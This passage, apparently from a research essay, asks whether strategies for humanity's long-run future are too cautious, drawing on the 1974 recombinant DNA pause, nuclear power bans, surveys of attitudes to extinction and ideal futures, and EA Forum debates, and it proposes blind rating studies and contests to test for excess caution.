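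The researchers should write down how they will choose cases before they look at any. Otherwise, a critic of caution will choose restrictions that dragged on for no good reason, and a supporter will choose ones that ended promptly. The rule might be to include every technology since 1945 that scientists or governments stopped somewhere, at least 30 years ago, because they feared serious, lasting harm. For each case, the researchers would record the dates, the feared harm, what people learned and what people lost because of the restriction. They would then work out what people following a cautious strategy, and people following a bolder one, would have done at each stage.

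#### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms to make recombinant DNA. On 26 July 1974, the biochemist Paul Berg and his colleagues published a letter in *Science* asking researchers to stop some of this work. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, many scientists protested, but everyone observed the pause, the first voluntary one in the history of science.

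The request covered two types of experiment, as *Trust in Science* explains. One put genes for antibiotic resistance or bacterial toxins into self-copying pieces of DNA. The other joined such pieces to DNA from animal viruses, including some that cause cancer. The worry was that altered bacteria might escape from a laboratory and spread disease.

The pause was to last until an international conference had considered the risks. The conference met at Asilomar in California from 24 to 27 February 1975, according to Imperiale and Casadevall (2025), in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*. About 150 scientists attended, along with lawyers and 16 journalists. The conference decided, though not unanimously, that the work should go ahead under strict guidelines. It adopted two principles, according to *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment*: scientists should make containment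 part of an experiment's design, and its strength should match the estimated risk as closely as possible. In May, a committee approved the National Academy of Sciences' *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1975).

The pause lasted seven months. During that time, scientists worked out how to sort experiments by risk and contain them, but they did not find out whether the experiments were dangerous. That evidence came from the millions of recombinant DNA experiments that researchers carried out over the next twenty years, without any documented harm to public health.

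This gives different results for different kinds of caution. A strategy of waiting for proof of safety would have continued the pause in February 1975, perhaps indefinitely, because the proof came from the experiments the pause prohibited. A strategy that allowed contained trials would have ended the pause when the scientists did. A bold strategy would never have paused. In hindsight, that would have done no harm, but nobody knew that in 1974. The good record came partly from work under the guidelines, so it doesn't show that the precautions were unnecessary.

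The losses from the pause are hard to measure in money. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* quotes Francis Black of Yale, who warned at an earlier Asilomar meeting that safety precautions would reduce the number of research grants and slow work on cancer. As a rough upper limit, suppose the pause delayed all the technology's benefits by seven months, which is about 1.2% of the benefits over 50 years. The pause was then worth it if it reduced the chance of losing all of them, through an accident or a public backlash, by more than 1.2 percentage points. The guidelines lasted longer than the pause and probably caused larger losses.

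#### Nuclear power

Restrictions on nuclear power began at about the same time, but many of them lasted. In 1976, California stopped approving new nuclear plants until the federal government had approved a permanent way to dispose of the most dangerous waste. The government had still not done so in 2024. Austrians voted in November 1978, by 50.5% to 49.5%, not to switch on a reactor that was already finished, and their parliament then banned nuclear power. Italians voted against it in 1987, the year after the Chernobyl disaster, and closed their last reactors in 1990. Germany closed its last three reactors in April 2023. Sweden's parliament, by contrast, planned after a 1980 referendum to close every reactor by 2010, but voted in 2010 to allow new ones.

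People feared that nuclear power would cause accidents, leave waste that stayed dangerous for thousands of years and spread nuclear weapons. They learned a lot about accidents, mostly from countries that kept their reactors. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979 released little radiation and led to better operator training. Chernobyl was far worse. In 2005, United Nations agencies estimated that its radiation would eventually kill up to 4,000 of the people most exposed to it.

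The restrictions may have caused more deaths than that, depending on what replaced the reactors. Health researchers have estimated that coal power in Europe causes roughly 25 deaths per terawatt-hour, mostly through air pollution. A large reactor produces about eight terawatt-hours a year, so at that rate using coal instead would cause about 200 deaths a year. Replacing 20 large reactors with coal would cause about 4,000 deaths a year.

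That comparison is rough. Coal plants with good filters kill fewer people, and gas, wind and solar power replaced some reactors. Companies also cancelled many reactors because they were too expensive, so caution does not explain every reactor that was never built. The comparison also leaves out the danger that civilian reactors might help more countries build nuclear weapons, which could outweigh everything else.

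A strategy based only on the dangers of reactors would probably have favored the bans, especially after 1986. A strategy based on the total danger with and without reactors might have favored keeping the reactors, at least where coal was the alternative. A strategy could therefore be cautious about reactors while accepting too much danger from coal.

#### What two cases can support

Recombinant DNA and nuclear power show that a pause can end within months and that a restriction can last for decades, but not which is more common. Someone who starts with no idea how often restrictions last, and learns that one of two did, can be 95% confident only that the true proportion is between about 9% and 91%. Twenty cases, half of which lasted, would narrow this to between about 30% and 70%. These ranges are valid only if the cases were chosen by a neutral rule. If a researcher picks one case because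 the restriction ended and another because it lasted, the two cases provide no evidence about the proportion.

The number of cases also depends on how the researcher counts. Nuclear power could be a single case of a restriction that mostly lasted, or dozens of national cases, including Austria, where the ban lasted, and Sweden, where parliament reversed its decision. But the national cases are not independent, since Chernobyl frightened people in many countries at once. The rule for choosing cases should therefore define what counts as one case.

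At least four differences might explain why the DNA pause ended and the restrictions on nuclear plants didn't, but with only two technologies to compare, nobody can tell which ones mattered. The DNA pause covered only some experiments, and a conference was already planned to review it. The scientists who stopped the work were the people who most wanted to resume it, and they could do so in small, contained steps. By contrast, California made approval of new plants depend on a decision that somebody else had to make, and voters in Austria and Italy had little to gain personally from reopening the question.

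The comparison does give researchers hypotheses to test on a larger sample. One is that pauses with a fixed review date end sooner than pauses with a condition that might never be met. Another is that people learn more from contained trials than from waiting. But even a large sample would not include a worldwide pause on settling space or building new kinds of minds. Such a pause would leave nobody outside it to learn from, whereas Austria could still learn from France after banning nuclear power, and later generations of Austrians could see what they were missing.

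## What researchers and the public say they would choose

Psychologists, pollsters and philosophers have asked what kind of future people want, but they have rarely made people choose between a safe, modest future and a better one that carries more risk. Their work is still more direct evidence than past restrictions on technology, which show only what some societies did when they were afraid.

### How bad the public thinks extinction would be

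Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, asked people to compare three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity, and one that kills everybody. The philosopher Derek Parfit had argued that the difference between the last two is much greater than the difference between the first two, because only extinction prevents all future generations. About 23% of a British sample agreed. Agreement was about half in another group, reminded that survivors could recover and have a long future, and about 77% in a third, told that humanity would go on to a very long future, better than today in every way.

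This suggests that most people care about the quality of the future as well as survival. But the last description also presented the long future as certain, while the reminder presented it only as possible. It also included vivid details, such as a world without war, crime or sadness. To separate these effects, researchers could tell one group that a long and mediocre future is certain.

The experiment also doesn't show how much safety people would give up for a better future. It describes utopia mostly by listing evils that have disappeared, and a cautious planner would be happy with that world. To measure ambition, researchers would have to ask people to imagine that such a world was guaranteed, then ask what risk of extinction they would accept for an even better one.

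### How much people want

People's ideals for their own lives can be modest. Hornsey and colleagues (2018), in *How Much Is Enough in a Perfect World?*, asked more than 8,000 people what levels of health, intelligence, lifespan and other goods they would choose if there were no practical limits. The median ideal lifespan was 90 years, and it rose only to 120 when people imagined a pill that would keep them young forever. The median ideal IQ was about 130, a score that roughly one person in 44 already reaches.

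Most people may want no more than this, or they may have chosen from the range they knew, since the longest confirmed human life lasted 122 years. A healthy woman of 119 might well want another year, and then another, in which case the answer she gave when younger would be a poor guide to what she would choose.

People disagree about what an ideal society would be like. In *Profiles of an Ideal Society*, Fernando and colleagues (2023) studied people in Australia, China, Britain and the United States, and found that most of their ideals fell into four types: modern and green, primitivist, futurist and religious. A futurist might find the primitivist's ideal world dull, and a compromise between their ideals might please neither.

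Recent surveys about AI measure people's fears more than their ideals. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, polled 2,000 US adults in autumn 2025 and found that 64% thought developers should either wait until superhuman AI was proven safe and controllable or never build it. This figure combines people who would never build it, which rules out many extremely ambitious futures, with people who would go ahead after proof and may want such a future. The phrase "proven safe" probably also attracted support, since few people would say they wanted something unproven.

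Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed people before and after a Harvard event about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book Soares co-wrote. After the event, the 89 people who answered both surveys gave a median estimate of 70% for the chance that unimpeded AI development would kill or severely disempower humanity. Attendees were probably more worried than most people, and they had just heard the case for worrying. The questions were about danger rather than preferred futures, so someone who answered 70% could want either a vast civilisation or a small one.

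Government spending rules offer indirect evidence. In *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (Tremlett, 2025), an online discussion on the EA Forum, MacAskill said that the US government values preventing one death at about $10 million. At that rate, Americans should be willing to pay over $1 trillion to reduce the chance of a catastrophe that would kill them all by 0.1 percentage points. By contrast, he thought hardly anyone was interested in making the best use of resources outside the solar system. Toby Tremlett, who runs the Forum's events, doubted that the figure officials use for small risks could be applied to extinction. Another participant noted that governments spend far more per life on air safety than on preventing disease.

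If MacAskill is right about the difference in interest, strategies that need wide support will get it much more easily if they aim for survival than if they aim for an ambitious future. The survey researcher David Moss suggested that this might depend on what people are asked to support. For example, "promoting democracy" might be more popular than "reducing risk from AI", although he said his team's early work did not suggest this.

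### Gambles with life

In Forethought's paper on maxipok, MacAskill and Assadi mention straw polls about a gamble with an even chance of immediate death or an indefinitely long life in which every experience is as good as possible. People were generally unwilling to take it. MacAskill and Assadi don't report how many people they asked or the exact wording. They treat the refusals as some evidence that the best possible experiences are not enormously better than ordinary good ones, but accept that a desire not to die could explain them.

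That desire probably explains a great deal. Suppose someone expects to live for 40 more good years, and winning would give her only 1,000 years of bliss. If she refuses because the gamble has a lower expected value, she must think a year of bliss is worth less than 8% of an ordinary good year, which is absurd. Risk aversion alone is not a convincing explanation either. Under Buchak's theory, with r(p) = p^k, it would require k above 4.6, well beyond the limit of about 2.6 that Buchak considers reasonable. More likely, people fear death itself, care less about distant years or don't believe in the prize.

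MacAskill and Assadi also offer readers a choice that doesn't involve death. Readers can have ten years as good as the best experiences of their lives, or three days of the best possible experience followed by years that are no better or worse than being unconscious. Ten years is about 1,200 times as long as three days, so people who prefer the ten years seem to think the best possible experience is less than 1,200 times as good as their own best. MacAskill and Assadi think the ten years are better, or at least that the answer is unclear.

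They warn that this may be a failure of imagination, since nobody has had the best possible experience. They also see a reason for doubt in evolution, because an animal can lose all its chances of having offspring within minutes but can't gain anything comparable that quickly. Natural selection may therefore have made intense pain much easier to cause than intense joy, and minds with a different origin might feel joys as intense as our worst pains.

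At the symposium, MacAskill described a choice for humanity between a certain common-sense utopia and a gamble with a 10% chance of one 20 times the size and a 90% chance of extinction. The gamble has twice the expected value if value grows in proportion to size, but he thought choosing it would be problematic. Lukas Gloor replied that common-sense utopia is attractive partly because people now alive would live on in it. Someone may therefore refuse the gamble to protect those people, even if she thinks the larger civilisation would be far better. To test this, researchers could ask some people to suppose that extinction would come only after everybody now alive had died of old age.

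### The Forum's vote

From 17 to 23 March 2025, the EA Forum held a debate week on whether extra effort should go into preventing extinction or into improving the futures in which we survive. As Tremlett explained in *Announcing* (2025), users could place their picture on a line from strong disagreement to strong agreement and add a comment. *Best of*, the post that closed the week, shows the final vote as an image and gives no count or average in its text. The comments are more useful here than the vote, because people who voted the same way often had quite different reasons.

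Many of those who favoured preventing extinction doubted that anyone could reliably improve the distant future. In *Discussion Thread* (Tremlett, 2025), one voter thought that making good futures better was probably more important, but much harder. *Existential Choices Debate Week* notes that people kept asking what anyone could do to make the future better. Tremlett favoured survival partly because he was uneasy about shaping the future in any detail. He thought that visions he would have accepted a century ago would probably seem bad to him today.

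Many people on the other side wanted to prevent suffering, especially among animals and digital minds, and some thought a long future would be worse than none. So neither vote shows whether someone would be satisfied with a modest future. Only a few comments came close to addressing that question. One voter preferred a bad human society to none, while another thought survival was a very low bar.

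Voters also disagreed about what extinction meant. The official definition was the end of all intelligent life that began on Earth, so human extinction would not necessarily count if the AI system that caused it survived. One voter openly ignored this definition because it differed so much from the ordinary meaning. At the symposium, Moorhouse put the chance of extinction this century, as officially defined, at much less than 1%. MacAskill put the chance of passing a point of no return at 1% to 5%. Greg Colbourn, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, put it at about 90%, because he thought the AI systems that replaced us would probably not be alive or matter morally.

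Some people changed their minds. A voter quoted in *Discussion Thread* felt "much more uncertain" after reading arguments on the other side, and another found the question much harder after realising he had misread it. The changes the site displayed early in the week are unreliable, because a bug updated everyone's comments whenever anyone changed a vote. In the Forum's first debate week, on AI welfare in July 2024, 53 of 558 voters (just under 10%) moved by at least a quarter of the line, according to *AI Welfare Debate Week retrospective*.

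The voters were Forum readers who chose to take part, so they don't represent the public or researchers as a whole. The comments may still be a fair sample of the voters' views. In the October 2024 debate week on animal welfare and global health, the average vote was 0.70 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.72 among the 146 people who commented.

Even a vote that split exactly in half would reveal little about how divided the community is in general. *Propose a debate topic* (Tremlett, 2026) advises people to choose statements that will split the Forum. Tremlett thinks the October 2024 topic came close to producing too much agreement, and says it is very hard to avoid framing a statement in a leading way.

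One voter suggested a short survey of the assumptions behind people's votes, such as their estimates of extinction risk. It could also ask how they would vote if both kinds of work were equally likely to succeed, which would separate what they want from what they think is possible.

### Rating the futures that researchers recommend

A researcher's vote on priorities doesn't show whether the futures described in published work are unambitious. A research group could test this more directly by having people rate those futures without knowing who proposed them.

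The group would list every book, article and working paper from the past ten years that recommends a strategy for humanity over a century or more. It would then draw 120 of them at random, with at most two by the same lead author.

It would also collect three further sets of 120 futures to compare with these:

- People outside the field, such as nurses, engineers, farmers and novelists from several countries, would each recommend a strategy and describe the world it should lead to in 200 years.
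- Other outsiders would do the same, but with an instruction to be as ambitious as they could.
- Researchers in the field would write anonymously, with the same instruction to be ambitious.

Everyone has to recommend a strategy because people who only describe a wish don't have to think about how it could go wrong.

Writers who didn't know the purpose of the study would rewrite all 480 futures in the same plain style and at the same length, adding nothing the originals didn't imply. For a quarter of them, a second writer would independently write another version. If two versions of one paper differed as much as versions of two different papers, that paper would not imply any particular future. This might be true of Viatopia, which would make it vague but not bland.

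Six members of the public would then score each version from 0 to 10 on five qualities:

- scale: how much life and activity the future contains
- diversity: how differently its people live
- novelty: how far it goes beyond anything that exists today
- reversibility: how easily its people could change course
- worst case: how mild the result would be if the strategy failed

Individual raters would often disagree, but averaging their scores would remove much of the random error. If two raters' scores typically had a correlation of 0.3, the average of six raters would have a reliability of about 0.72, where 1 means no random error. The raters would also guess which of the four sets each future came from, and the disguise would have failed if they were right much more than a quarter of the time.

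Low scores for scale and novelty alone would not show that researchers are too cautious, because accepting less of both may make a strategy safer. The group should therefore average the first three scores into an ambition score and the last two into a safety score. Before collecting any ratings, it should publish the rule for comparing the field's published futures with those of the outsiders given no special instruction.

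| Result for the field's published futures | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| Ambition at least 1 point lower, safety less than half a point higher | Too cautious |
| Ambition at least 1 point lower, safety at least half a point higher | A trade-off that the scores can't settle |
| Ambition less than 1 point lower, or higher | No sign of too much caution |

If scores typically differed from their set's average by 2 points, the difference between two averages would have a margin of error of about half a point. A result near a limit in the table would therefore need a larger study.

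A separate rule would cover how much the futures vary. The group could, for example, call the field's futures too alike if the standard deviation of their ambition scores was less than three-quarters of the outsiders'. With 120 futures in each set, a measured ratio of 0.75 would have a 95% range of about 0.63 to 0.90. With only 20, the range would be about 0.48 to 1.18, so the field's futures might be more varied than the outsiders'.

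Greater variety isn't always better, since some outsiders might propose terrible worlds. The raters should also say whether they would want each future for humanity, and the group should repeat the comparison using only futures most raters would accept.

The anonymous researchers' futures would help explain a result of "too cautious". If they were as bold as the ambitious outsiders' futures, the field would not lack imagination, and the caution in its published work would come from judgement or convention. If they were still tame, the cause might be a lack of imagination or a shared taste for modest futures.

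At ten minutes per rating, the 600 versions would take 600 hours to rate. At $30 an hour, the raters would cost $18,000, and paying the writers would add to this.

### Contests as cheaper checks

A research institute could start smaller, with a contest. *Events on the EA Forum* lists a Criticism and Red Teaming Contest and a Creative Writing Contest among past events. Red-teaming means asking people to attack a plan to find its weaknesses. The institute could offer one prize for the best argument that its strategy is too cautious and an equal prize for the best argument that it is too reckless. If it offered only the first, it would learn little from receiving many complaints about caution.

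A contest like this can expose a particular mistake, such as a pause with no way to end it, but it can't show how common the mistake is. Entrants may also avoid criticisms they expect the judges to dismiss, especially if they hope to work for those judges later. Anonymous entries and judges from outside the field would reduce this problem.

Contests that ask people to describe the future test imagination more directly. In 2022, the Future of Life Institute held one in which entrants described a hopeful world in 2045, where artificial general intelligence had existed for at least five years. They had to provide a timeline and stories of daily life, so they couldn't just make a vague promise of abundance. But the rules excluded major wars and other catastrophes, so the entries can't show how much danger people would accept for a better world. The 2045 setting also leaves out most of the period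 that a long-run strategy covers.

Researchers who study contests like this should rate all the entries, not just the winners. If the entries varied widely but the winners were much alike, the judges' taste would be a likely reason. An institute could check this using past contests.

### People with similar backgrounds

Researchers might recommend similar futures because they have similar training, friends and funders. The biographies of the five invited guests at the Forum's symposium show some of these links. MacAskill and Mogensen both worked at Oxford, and MacAskill had co-founded Mogensen's institute. Tyler John advised philanthropists and had written a philosophy dissertation on longtermism. Colbourn funded projects in the field. The guests still disagreed sharply about extinction, so similar backgrounds don't guarantee similar conclusions.

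Funding could make a field more uniform even if there were no good argument for caution. Suppose half of all applicants propose cautious projects and half propose bold ones of equal quality, and a funder accepts 30% of the cautious projects and 15% of the bold ones. Two-thirds of the funded projects are then cautious. If the people who run funded projects train the next applicants, and each new group proposes cautious and bold projects in the same proportions as the last funded group, the cautious share of funded projects rises to 80% in the second round and about 89% in the third. A funder with an equally strong preference for bold projects would make the field bolder just as quickly. Cremer and Kemp, for instance, think the field's narrow membership has made it too ambitious.

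Agreement among similar people is also weaker evidence than it appears. If the errors in 120 researchers' judgements have a pairwise correlation of 0.1, the average of those judgements is only about as reliable as the average of nine independent ones.

Concern about reputation could have the same effect on what researchers publish. In *jackva's quick takes*, jackva criticised the debate week, arguing that publicly weighing extinction against other losses would alienate people and seem out of touch to more than 95% of those trying to do good. Another Forum user worried that improving the future often means capturing more of it for one's own values, and thought much of this work should be private. If researchers follow such advice, the futures they describe in print will be tamer than the ones they discuss with colleagues.

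None of this shows that the arguments for caution are wrong. Researchers could test how much the arguments themselves matter by asking people with no ties to the field to recommend a strategy before and after a week spent studying the best cases for caution and for ambition. If most moved towards caution, it would be less likely that the field's views come from a shared background. If about as many moved towards ambition as towards caution, researchers would have more reason to suspect that their own agreement came from their training, colleagues or funders.
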